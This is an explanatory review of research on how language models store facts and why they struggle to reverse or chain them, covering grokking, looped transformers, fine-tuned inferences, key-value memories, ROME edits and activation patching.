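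They think the model switches because computing the answers takes less storage than memorizing them. Memorizing the whole dataset would mean storing 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop facts, or 313,600 in total. Computing the two-hop answers takes at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 entries. Weight decay favors the solution that needs less storage, and stronger weight decay did speed up grokking. So did a higher ratio of two-hop examples to single facts. With 18 two-hop examples per single fact, the model reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data. Enlarging the dataset at the same ratio made no such difference.

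No training example used the set-aside facts as the second hop, so storing a copy of them in the later layers would not have lowered the loss, and the model did not store one.

*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, from the research group EleutherAI, supports this account with a different method. It examined how much models of different sizes could learn, and the results fit the idea that a model must learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions without a chain of thought, but not to answer them with a chain of thought.

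*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) disputes the link between grokking and the two-step mechanism. In transformers that reuse the same weights in different layers, it found that models that had not grokked already followed the same reasoning path as grokked models on familiar kinds of question. Grokking consisted of connecting memorized facts to that path. The paper also found that a model can grok without using the two-step mechanism, or acquire the mechanism without grokking.

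### Why comparison is easier

Wang and colleagues then trained transformers to compare two entities, for example to identify which of two people is younger. This also requires two facts, the people's ages, and again the models did well on new questions only after long training. This time they also succeeded on facts that had never been part of a comparison in training.

The two lookups in an age comparison don't depend on each other, whereas in a two-hop question the second lookup can't begin until the first has finished. Both names are in the comparison question, so the early layers can retrieve both ages at the same time, and the later layers only have to compare them. One copy of each fact in the early layers is enough, even for facts that the model has seen only on their own.

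The researchers also built a harder comparison task, on which a model trained on the facts did far better than models given them in a prompt. The data omitted some people's ages and only compared them with people whose ages were given. To compare two people whose ages were missing, a model had to search thousands of facts for others who linked them. A transformer trained at length on this material scored 99.3%. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the facts in their prompts, scored at most 33.3% and 37.3%, where guessing would score 33.3%. They did worse when asked to write out their reasoning. Newer models may do better than these two from 2024, but the result shows that long training can organize facts in a way that a model reading them for the first time may not manage.

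The transformer had also inferred most of the missing ages, even though its training never required them. This goes beyond the word association that may explain part of the fine-tuned Gemini's success on syllogisms.

### Which fact has to be familiar

The test by Wang and colleagues set aside both facts in a chain, so it could not show which one caused the failure. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of data and network but tested every combination of set-aside facts and facts that had been part of two-hop training. They also tested a looped version of the network, in which the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four.

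| First fact | Second fact | Standard transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in two-hop training | Used in two-hop training | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| Set aside | Used in two-hop training | Improved later, and only partly | 97% |
| Used in two-hop training | Set aside | Near chance | 97% |
| Set aside | Set aside | Near chance | 84% |

The standard transformer can therefore chain two facts only if it has been trained to use the second one as a second hop, though the first can be a fact it has seen only on its own.

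A swapping experiment shows why the model can answer two-hop questions whose first fact was set aside. The researchers replaced the bridge entity's vector in a two-hop question with a vector for the same entity taken from a different fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later, the model represented an entity in nearly the same way whichever fact had led to it, and the answer stayed correct after the swap. Swaps using vectors from set-aside facts began to work at about the time the model improved on questions with a set-aside first fact.

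For the second hop, Zhang and colleagues found that the later layers do very little when a model answers a single-fact question. By layer 5, the model's internal vector already contains the answer, and a simple linear calculation converts it into the output. Training only on "Hay was born in Showing" therefore teaches the later layers to pass on "Showing", but not to find it from "Hay" and "born". To test this, the researchers gave the later layers extra training in which the set-aside facts arrived as internal vectors instead of words. This substantially improved accuracy on the questions that had failed, even without new two-hop examples.

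This may also explain a result that puzzled Balesni and colleagues. Their models could chain an invented first fact with a real second one, such as who created Scala, but not with an invented second one. The invented second facts had appeared only on their own in training, and a standard transformer fails in that case. Pretraining, however, had probably included many sentences that referred to Scala indirectly and then relied on the fact about its creator. Nobody has checked the pretraining data for such sentences. If the explanation is right, models should fail to chain a real first fact with an invented second one.

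Balesni's models were also far from the conditions for grokking. They made one pass through their training data, which had one two-hop fact for every two single facts in the demonstrated chains. Wang's data had 7.2 two-hop facts for every single fact. Yao, Du and colleagues found in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* that the number of layers a model needs grows linearly with the number of hops, while the amount of training data it needs grows exponentially.

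### Using the same layers twice

A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same weights more than once. A fact stored in those weights is available on every pass, so it doesn't need a second copy. Wang and colleagues had already found that sharing weights between the lower and upper halves of the network led to some success on set-aside facts, though slowly.

Fu and colleagues tested looped transformers on a harder task. They built two separate sets, each with 500 entities and 5,000 facts, and trained on single facts from both sets but on two-hop questions from only one. An ordinary looped transformer scored 71.1% on new two-hop questions about that set and 8.3% on questions about the other. Zhang's looped model did much better on its set-aside facts, probably because these made up only 5% of the data and concerned entities that also appeared in two-hop examples. Zhang's data also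 had several times as many two-hop examples per fact.

After the first pass, the model gave the correct bridge entity a probability of essentially 1, so a failure to find it does not explain the 8.3% result. But the vector representing the entity pointed in a rather different direction from the vector the network receives when it reads the entity's name. Their cosine similarity was about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same direction. The second pass therefore could not use the first pass's output well.

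To confirm this, the researchers altered the vector between the two passes, without any further training:

new vector = (1 − α) × old vector + α × input vector of the entity the model currently predicts

The input vector is the one the network would receive if the text contained the entity's name. With α at 0.1, accuracy on the second set rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With α at about 0.5, accuracy approached 100% on both sets.

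DiscoLoop builds this correction into the network. Between passes, at each position, it averages the input vectors of all words, weighting each by the probability the model currently gives that word, and adds the result to the existing vector. The model was nearly perfect on both sets. When the facts and questions were written as English sentences, it scored about 95% on the second set, while the ordinary looped model still failed there.

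It is less clear how much this would help a full-scale language model. When Fu and colleagues pretrained models with 440 million weights on 20 billion tokens, DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary loop. These benchmarks don't test two-hop recall specifically.

### A fact the model can state but not use

The form of the bridge entity also matters in models without loops. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) used fine-tuning to change a fact about a real entity, for example by teaching the model that a person is now a citizen of Japan. It then tested the model on questions such as who the head of state of that person's country is. Other researchers call failure to answer such questions despite having learned the new fact the knowing–using gap.

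Three models with 7 to 8 billion weights repeated the new facts almost perfectly, but correctly answered only 30% of the two-hop questions. Before the change, they had correctly answered 51% to 54% of the questions about the same people using the original facts. In at least a quarter of their errors, they named the bridge entity, such as "Japan", instead of the head of state.

Shi examined the vector at the point in the question where the model should have represented the new country, and found that it was usually still closer to the old one. Replacing it with the vector that the original model produces when it reads the new country's name raised a Qwen model's accuracy on one version of the questions from between 21% and 28% to about 55%. The second hop therefore worked more often when it received the right input.

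Shi's training method, LEGIBLE, adds a loss term that pulls the vector for a phrase describing that person's country of citizenship toward the vector the model produces when it reads "Japan". Accuracy on the changed facts rose to between 62% and 71%. On Balesni's questions about fictional people and real entities, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 17% to 49%, compared with 67% when the question named the real entity.

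Models trained with either of the two loss terms that Balesni and colleagues had tried scored no more than 22% on the same test. One term pulled the vector toward the bridge entity as an output word, and the other pulled it toward the entity's input vector. The second resembles the correction that worked in DiscoLoop, but DiscoLoop feeds the vector back into the first layer, which normally receives input vectors. In a standard transformer, the second hop reads the bridge entity in the middle layers, where the network represents words differently.

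Each of these questions combined a new first fact with a second fact from pretraining, so the results do not show that a model could combine two facts learned separately through fine-tuning. Shi's tests also included questions in which the new fact came second, and models given ordinary fine-tuning answered 81% to 89% of these correctly. But the answer was the name the models had just been trained to produce, so they may have succeeded without combining the two facts.

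### Why writing down the bridge entity helps

When a model writes "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in", it copies a fact from its weights, Russ's marriage, into the context. The network then processes the token "Hay" from the first layer, so the early layers, where the model stored Hay's birthplace, can retrieve it as they did in training. The vector for Hay is also in the form those layers were trained on, because it comes from the word itself.

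DiscoLoop imitates part of this process inside the network by converting a prediction back into an input before the next pass. Chain of thought does the same by writing each prediction out as a token, so the model gets as many passes as it writes tokens. Chain of thought therefore doesn't need a second copy of each fact or training on that fact as a second hop.

Models may still need training examples that write out the steps. When Balesni and colleagues removed the worked chains of thought from the fine-tuning data, the models recalled single facts as well as before but did much worse when they used a chain of thought to answer two-hop questions.

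The model also has to be able to recall each step. Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Omanic* with four-hop questions that combine real facts with some calculation. They grouped the questions by how many of the four steps a model got wrong when asked about them separately. A chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 21.9 points, from about 60%, when the model got all four steps right, but made almost no difference when it got three wrong.

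The direction of each fact matters for the same reason. Suppose the only training text about Hay's birthplace were "Showing is the birthplace of Hay". A model could write "Hay" correctly but would then have to recall the birthplace from the name, the reverse of the order in its training text. Chain of thought does not make that recall any easier.

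## Which inferences do trained facts support?

Models can draw some inferences from facts they learn in training. After training on a sentence that places a man in Tokyo, a model can often correctly answer which language people speak in his city, although no training document mentions his language. Such inferences tend to work when the new fact links a name to something the model has already learned well, and to fail when the question reverses the order of the training sentence or requires a second new fact.

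### A new fact joined to an old one

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, fine-tuned OLMo, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 20 sentences such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". They then had it complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak", which requires the new fact first and then an old one, the language of Tokyo. In a second experiment, the old fact came first. The model learned that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, and then had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple.

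The score is the right answer's position when the model ranks all 20 possible answers by probability. The top position counts as 0, and guessing would average 9.5. The researchers repeated the training with some of the model's 32 layers fixed, so that those layers could not store anything new:

| Layers kept fixed | New fact first (language) | New fact second (mayor) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
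| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no training) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

In the first three rows the model recalled the trained facts perfectly, so the differences between those rows come from where it stored the facts. A fact stored in the early layers can serve as the first step of an inference, and one stored in the last layers can serve as the second. Ordinary fine-tuning stores the fact in both places, though more of it in the early and middle layers.

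Zhang and colleagues found that a standard transformer can use a fact as a second step only after being trained to use it that way. The mayor questions complicate this finding, because OLMo had no such training on the new mayors but still scored 1.80, far better than guessing. However, ranking 20 names is easier than producing the right one, and the other models Feng and colleagues tested did worse on this kind of question.

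### Why the order of training matters

Feng and colleagues attribute such an inference to three groups of network components. One group stores the new fact as changes to its weights. "Upstream" components turn the question into a form that retrieves the fact, and "downstream" components convert the retrieved "Tokyo" into "Japanese". Fine-tuning on one sentence changes the first group, but the other two must already exist.

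The researchers propose that models learn to make such inferences in pretraining, whenever they train on a consequence of a fact they already know. Suppose a model knows where a woman lives and then trains on a sentence about the language of her city. It can lower its loss by memorizing the sentence, or by recalling the city and converting it into a language. The second method also works for other people. If the model trains on the sentence before it knows her city, it can only memorize it.

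To test this, the researchers paired each city with a random animal and invented two verbs, so that if Tokyo's animal was the tiger, "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained OLMo on both kinds of sentence for 80 people, and then on only the "dax" sentences for 20 new people. OLMo inferred the new people's animals much better if it had learned the first 80 people's cities before their animals, or both mixed together, than if it had learned the animals first. It had memorized the sentences about the first 80 people equally well in every order. The model that learned the animals first still inferred a little, which the theory doesn't explain.

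In another test, the researchers isolated the weight changes that came from learning the animals after the cities and added them to a copy of the model that had learned different cities for the same 80 names. This copy had never trained on sentences about animals, but the correct animals for its own cities rose from an average rank of 9.13 to 1.13. Adding changes from a model that had learned only the animals improved the average rank only to 8.38. The first set of changes therefore contained a general method for getting from city to animal, along with some memorized answers.

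The effect is sensitive to training settings. At a learning rate about three times higher, OLMo learned the facts just as well but drew the inferences much less reliably. Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 showed the same pattern more weakly and needed different settings. If a model fails to draw an inference after one fine-tuning run, that is therefore weak evidence that it can't.

### False conclusions by the same route

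A model that learns to infer an animal from a city cannot check whether the link is more than a coincidence. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that the same tendency to associate things that occur together produces both valid inferences from new facts and many false inferences.

Researchers fine-tuned five models on facts about invented people, such as the city each one lives in. For a fifth of the people, the training data also gave a second fact, such as the language they speak. The researchers then tested the models on the second fact for everyone else. In one version, people spoke the real language of their city. In the others, the researchers paired the two kinds of fact arbitrarily, so that everyone from a given country might code in Java. The models then tended to infer that Raul, who comes from that country, codes in Java too.

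The scores are again average positions, this time among ten candidates, five of each kind:

| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and color | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2, 7 billion | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
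| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The evidence for false conclusions is more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. A model that guessed at random among the five colors would average a score of 2. Several scores are close to that, and Qwen's two worst are well above it. But most scores are clearly better than 2, even though the model had only about four examples of each pairing.

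It's also debatable whether the conclusion about Raul is a mistake. If a model was trained on facts about four people from a country, and all four code in Java, Java is a sensible guess for a fifth, but it is an error to state that guess as a fact.

### Why two matrices generalize and one does not

Huang and colleagues use a one-layer transformer to explain this readiness to associate. Two weight matrices determine what an attention head contributes to a prediction. The value matrix selects what to copy from a token, and the output matrix converts it into scores for possible next words. Theorists often multiply the two into one matrix because the combined version can represent the same predictions, but training leads the two versions to different solutions.

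Suppose Alice and Raul both live in Paris, and the training data say that Alice speaks French but not what Raul speaks. The relevant scores form a small table:

| Input | Score for Paris | Score for French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | *g* |

Training fixes three entries and leaves *g* free. With a single combined matrix, gradient descent tends toward the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). Here the norm is √(3 + *g*²), which is smallest when *g* is 0, so the model learns nothing about Raul's language.

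With separate matrices, gradient descent keeps the entries of both small. The result is a combined matrix with a small nuclear norm, the quantity that Ma and colleagues used to analyze reversal. This table matches theirs after they had added identity statements: three entries are 1 and the fourth is free. As before, the norm is smallest when *g* is 1, so the model gives Raul the same language as Alice. This calculation leaves out the relations and the wrong answers, but the theorem includes them. It guarantees that the right conclusion outscores each wrong one by at least

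√(people with both facts / people with only the first fact)

up to a maximum of 1, the margin that training enforces on the facts it includes. With 4 people of one kind and 16 of the other, the guaranteed margin is 0.5. It is above zero even with a single example, and the formula takes no account of whether the link makes sense. The proof assumes that the model gives the person and the relation equal attention. In an experiment that trained the attention weights as well, both versions fitted the training data, but only the one with separate matrices answered the new questions.

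The same pressure toward simple weights doesn't produce reversals by itself. Raul's row has a trained entry that matches Alice's, but a model trained only on "Alice's husband is Bob" has no trained entry in Bob's row.

### Finding a hidden quantity in scattered documents

Fine-tuned models can infer facts that no single training document states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and five places with code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. One document might say that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. When asked which cities the code names stood for, the model answered correctly 56% of the time. Its training data included about 5,000 distances for each place, none of them to a city closer than 2,000 km.

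Models also learned a coin's bias from individual flips, and a function's definition from separate input-output pairs. They could work out a function's input from its output, although every training example gave the input first. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse didn't apply because the functions were simple rules, not arbitrary links between new names, and the model already knew from pretraining how to invert them. For example, a model that has learned that a function adds 14 can find the input by subtracting 14 from the output.

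Fine-tuning beat prompting on these tasks, but the test conditions favored fine-tuning because the prompts held at most 200 examples and the model could not write out its reasoning. The results were still unreliable. Models failed to define some of the functions and did poorly when each example came from one of two unnamed functions.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found a simple mechanism behind several of these results in a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion weights. When they fine-tuned a single layer, it mostly learned to add nearly the same vector to the activations, whatever the text. Training one such vector directly, and adding it wherever a place's code name appeared, worked as well as fine-tuning or better. The researchers suggest that the model already has a representation of Tokyo, for example, that it uses to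 answer many kinds of questions, so training only has to steer the code name toward that representation.

That would explain why the model can infer so much from so little, and why it needs an existing concept to do so. The model has no such concept for the fictional Daphne Barrington. But the mechanism may not be general. When the researchers fine-tuned all layers, the model inferred almost nothing about places or functions, possibly because it overfitted.

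Later work found the same spread in behavior. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts that a model trained to give 19th-century bird names began to act as if it lived in the 19th century, and that a model trained to write insecure code could report that its code was insecure. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that models can also infer from trained facts how reliable a source is, which would explain why they absorb more from reliable sources. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), models were trained on documents about a character and then fine-tuned on one of the character's behaviors. They then showed another of the character's behaviors, although the prompt gave no hint of who the character was.

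### Facts a model can recall but not build on

If new learning depends on what a model already represents, some old facts should be more useful than others. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, call a fact active if a model can build on it and inert if the model can only recall it. Their test works like this:

1. Start from a relation the model knows, such as the continent of each place: Paris and Munich are in Europe, and Tokyo is in Asia.
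2. Replace each continent with a randomly chosen animal, so that Europe becomes "crab" and Asia becomes "zebra".
3. Fine-tune the model on some of the places, such as Paris with "crab" and Tokyo with "zebra". The prompts present the animals as emblems in an invented novel and never mention continents.
4. Ask for the emblem of Munich, which the fine-tuning left out. The right answer is "crab".

The model can get this right only by using what it knows about Munich. Mehri and Schütze repeated the test with 70 relations and 11 open models with 2 billion to 27 billion weights.

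Before the fine-tuning, the researchers also measured how easily they could read each relation from the model's activations. For example, they trained a linear probe to predict the continent from the activations at a place's name, and tested it on places it had not trained on. Within each model, the probe's accuracy correlated with success on the new relation at *r* = 0.87 to 0.92 across the 70 relations. The model's recall of the original facts correlated less strongly, at 0.63 to 0.74. The correlation for probe accuracy was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for recall, the number of answers, the number of training examples and how often the names occur in pretraining text.

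A likely reason is that European places share a direction in the activations, so a model that learns to link that direction to "crab" applies the label to Munich as well as Paris. If the model instead stored each place's continent separately, learning the label for Paris would not affect how it labels Munich.

This account explains some of the errors, but most remain unexplained. If a model answered "zebra" for Munich, the researchers translated the answer back to "Asia" and checked whether Asia was among the probe's top three guesses for Munich. The probe's guesses accounted for 21.5% of all errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the errors. The original model's top three guesses accounted for 11.5%.

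The high correlation is also less surprising than it looks, because the probe and the fine-tuned model solve nearly the same problem. Each learns labels for some places and must extend them to the rest. The evidence is correlational, since nobody has made a relation easier for a probe to read and then tested whether models build on it better. The comparison with recall is more informative, because it shows that a model can state a fact reliably without being able to use it.

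Allen-Zhu and Li found an extreme case in models they trained from scratch on biographies of invented people. When each person had only one version of their biography, the models predicted the text with over 99% accuracy but scored zero on new questions about it, even in the forward direction. Training on several wordings of each biography fixed this.

### Combining new facts with each other

In Feng's experiments, one of the two facts was old. When both are new, the result depends on how the question combines them. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on facts from biomedical and academic databases. The models memorized at least 97% of the facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of the questions that chained two of them.

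Models answered 77% to 98% of the questions that asked what two facts had in common. For example, the protein ALB carries the drugs acitretin and propiolactone, and the model had to name the protein that carries both. The model had already been trained to answer "ALB" to a question about each drug, so models could often answer such questions by recalling only one of the two facts.

The chained questions failed partly because the facts were in the wrong layers. Dai and colleagues copied the first entity's activations from one layer into another, without adding any information, and accuracy rose to between 18% and 54%. These figures are an upper limit because the researchers picked the layers that worked best. A training method based on the same idea nearly doubled the scores of two Qwen models.

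Han and McClelland tested both reversals and chains in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*. They fine-tuned three models with 67 to 70 billion weights on an invented ranking of five famous Americans by chess skill. Each training example was a single sentence comparing two neighbors in the ranking, always in the same order, and the model had to say whether it was true or false.

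The fine-tuned models judged every trained sentence correctly but were at chance when the two names were swapped. On sentences about people one or two places further apart in the ranking, they scored between chance and perfect. They did better on sentences comparing the two people at the ends of the ranking, who Han and McClelland suspect are easier to learn. The top player always wins and the bottom player always loses, so a model could judge that pair from a general impression of each. Prior beliefs also affected accuracy, which averaged 79% over all test sentences when the ranking put Einstein above Elvis Presley and 73% when it put Presley first.

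### What usually works and what usually fails

The table covers models that answer without writing out their reasoning.

| Inference | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same fact in new words | After "Daphne Barrington is the director of…", say who she is | Usually works if the training text varies the wording |
| A new fact, then an old one | John Doe lives in Tokyo, so people in his city speak Japanese | Often works, but depends on the model and training settings |
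| A label for a familiar group | The emblem of Paris is a crab, so the emblem of Munich is too | Works when a linear probe can read the group from the activations |
| A familiar concept behind many examples | City 50337's distances show that it is Paris | Works for simple cases, unreliably |
| Undoing a simple rule | Find the input of a function from its output | Often works |
| What two new facts share | One protein carries both drugs | Usually works, perhaps by recalling one fact |
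| An accidental association | Others from Raul's country code in Java, so he does too | Models often draw it, although it doesn't follow |
| An old fact, then a new one | The temple is in Tokyo, so John Doe is the mayor of its city | Mixed |
| Position in a ranking | A beats B and B beats C, so A beats C | Mixed, and best for the two ends |
| Reversing an arbitrary fact | From the film to Daphne Barrington | Usually fails, except where related facts give the answer away |
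| Chaining two new facts | From Russ to his spouse's birthplace | Usually fails |

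## What does the gap say about how facts are stored?

The reversal curse is consistent with the idea that a network stores a fact as a one-way link from a key, usually the subject, to a value, the answer. Most of these links would be in the network's feed-forward layers. Two-hop failures fit this idea less well, because both facts can be stored in the weights without reaching the layers that combine them.

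### Keys and values in the weights

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer then processes each token's vector separately. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that these layers work like lookup tables:

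output = Σ f(*x* · *kᵢ*) × *vᵢ*, summing over all entries *i*

Here *x* is the token's vector, and f turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry has a key *kᵢ* and a value *vᵢ*, both lists of numbers in the weights. The better the token's vector matches a key, the more of that entry's value the layer adds to the vector. Attention also uses keys and values but computes them from the context, whereas these are the same for every prompt.

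To test the idea, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and chose 160 of its 65,536 keys at random. For each key, they found the 25 training passages that matched it best and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key in the lowest layer matched passages ending in "substitutes", and one in the top layer matched passages about television shows.

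The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top word matched the word that followed its key's best-matching passage up to 3.5% of the time. This is well above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but it leaves most entries unexplained. A typical passage also activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every single entry. A fact is therefore unlikely to occupy one entry the way it would occupy a row in a table. Researchers still use the formula, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), where lookup is one interpretation of what the layer does.

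### Why an entry works in one direction

Suppose a layer stores a single fact as the matrix W = *v kᵀ*. The vector *k* is what the network has after processing "Daphne Barrington", and *v* raises the probability of her film's title. If both vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, then

- W*k* = *v* (*k* · *k*) = *v*, so the name retrieves the film
- W*v* = *v* (*k* · *v*) = 0, so the film retrieves nothing

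The matrix contains the information a reverse lookup needs, because multiplying by its transpose gives Wᵀ*v* = *k*. But a transformer never multiplies by the transpose of a feed-forward matrix when it answers a question, so the network could not produce the reverse fact, even though someone with access to these weights could work it out.

### Changing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

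1. Run the model normally, so that it predicts "Seattle", and save all its activations.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less probable.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one saved activation and measure how much of the probability returns.

They did this for 1,000 facts in a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Putting back one vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, putting back the output of a single feed-forward layer recovered up to 6.6 points, while putting back the output of attention recovered only 1.6.

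Meng and colleagues then tried to change facts by editing one feed-forward matrix in the middle of the network. Their method, ROME, first finds a key *k\** by averaging the layer's activations at the end of "Space Needle" over 50 random opening texts. It then searches for a value *v\** that makes the model predict a new answer, such as "Paris", and updates the matrix:

new W = W + Λ (C⁻¹*k\**)ᵀ

C summarizes the keys that the layer receives on ordinary text, and using it limits the damage to other facts. Λ is a multiple of *v\** − W*k\**, scaled so that the new matrix maps *k\** to exactly *v\**.

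In a test of 7,500 edits that gave GPT-2 invented facts, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 100% of cases with the original wording and in 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the true answer was more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit.

These edits did not carry over to the reverse question. Meng and colleagues note that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle," so changing both takes two edits. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) built a benchmark for this problem and found that most of the editing methods it tested did badly on reverse questions. Putting the new fact in the prompt helped somewhat. The problem also affects diffusion language models, which can fill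 in a blank anywhere in a sentence. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that an edit to such a model can fail on the reverse question if it fits only one key, and proposes installing keys from both sides of the statement.

ROME's failure to change the answer to the reversed question is weaker evidence than it may seem that models store the two directions separately. If both directions depended on the same record, changing that record would change both answers. But ROME changes only what the subject's key retrieves, so an edit might leave the original record alone and override it when the subject's name appears.

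### What later work has qualified

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) showed that researchers can change a fact by editing weights outside the layers where causal tracing locates it. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored in the edited weights, even though Meng and colleagues' edits worked best in the middle layers that tracing had identified.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues found in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) that recall takes several steps and also involves attention. They studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" in GPT-2 and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The early feed-forward layers first add many related facts to the vector at the end of the subject's name. When they converted that vector into words, close to half of the top 50 were related to the subject. For "Iron Man",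 these included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Disabling ten early feed-forward layers reduced this share by about 88%, while disabling attention in the same layers reduced it by less than 30%.

Information about the relation ("is owned by") then reaches the last token, and finally attention heads in the upper layers pick the right attribute out of the subject's vector. The attention output favored the model's eventual answer in at least one layer for 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts. In 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of a single head already linked the subject to the answer, so some facts are partly stored in the attention weights.

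The subject's name therefore retrieves a bundle of attributes rather than a single answer, and the relation selects one of them. But recall still starts from the subject. For the model to answer a question about Barrington's film, the film's title would have to retrieve a bundle that includes her name. Nothing in this process adds her name to the title's bundle when the film is added to hers. The researchers did not test this directly, because they studied only prompts that ended just before the attribute and that the model completed correctly.

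### One shared record or a copy for each use

A database would store Barrington's film as one row in a table, with a column for the director and another for the title. A program can search either column, and correcting the row corrects the answer to both questions.

A transformer seems to keep a separate copy of a fact for each way of using it. One copy lets it recall the film from the name, and another, if training has produced it, lets it recall the name from the film. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that even models that learn to reverse facts through masked training seem to store two entries. A standard transformer needs another copy in its later layers to use a fact as the second step of a two-hop question. Each copy needs its own training, and editing one can leave the others out of date.

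In the bilinear models of Kim and colleagues, an edit to one fact carried over to its reverse. Separate copies are therefore a common result of training, but the transformer architecture doesn't require them.

### Facts that the computation doesn't reach

A competing explanation for some failures is that the weights hold the necessary facts, but the layers that would combine them don't receive them in time or in the right place. Dai and colleagues call the resulting difference between recall and reasoning the "Knowing–Using Gap". Their fine-tuning data included the facts that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug Mecasermin targets it. They tested whether the models could name the drug that targets the protein expressed in the embryo. Before fine-tuning, the models could recall only 4% to 6% of the facts.

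To find out whether the information was somewhere in the network, the researchers used self-patching, a form of the activation copying that earlier two-hop studies had used:

1. Run the model on the two-hop question and save the vectors for the first entity ("embryo") after one layer, the source.
2. Run the same question again, and replace the vectors for "embryo" after another layer, the target, with the saved ones.
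3. Let the remaining layers run, and check the answer.
4. Repeat for every pair of source and target layers.

When the source and target layers are the same, nothing changes, so those runs serve as a baseline. The other runs add no outside information, because every vector comes from the model's own processing of the question.

The table shows each model's results after training on 1,000 facts. In the last column, a question counts as correct if copying between any pair of layers produced the right answer.

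| Model and source of facts | Single facts recalled | Two-hop questions | Two-hop, best copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights, biomedical | 99.8% | 7.8% | 44.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion, biomedical | 99.7% | 11.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion, biomedical | 99.6% | 12.4% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion, biomedical | 99.4% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion, biomedical | 99.3% | 12.6% | 40.4% |
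| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, biomedical | 98.6% | 18.2% | 45.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion, academic | 99.1% | 4.6% | 28.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion, academic | 98.6% | 5.2% | 28.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion, academic | 98.2% | 6.8% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion, academic | 97.5% | 8.2% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion, academic | 97.4% | 6.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, academic | 97.5% | 7.2% | 22.2% |

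Copying raised two-hop accuracy by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. The most useful copies went into the middle layers, some from late layers and others from early ones. The copies from late layers fit the idea that the model works out the first step too late, but the copies from early layers don't, because their information was already available before the middle layers ran. Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stores new facts in early and late layers, while the reasoning happens in the middle ones.

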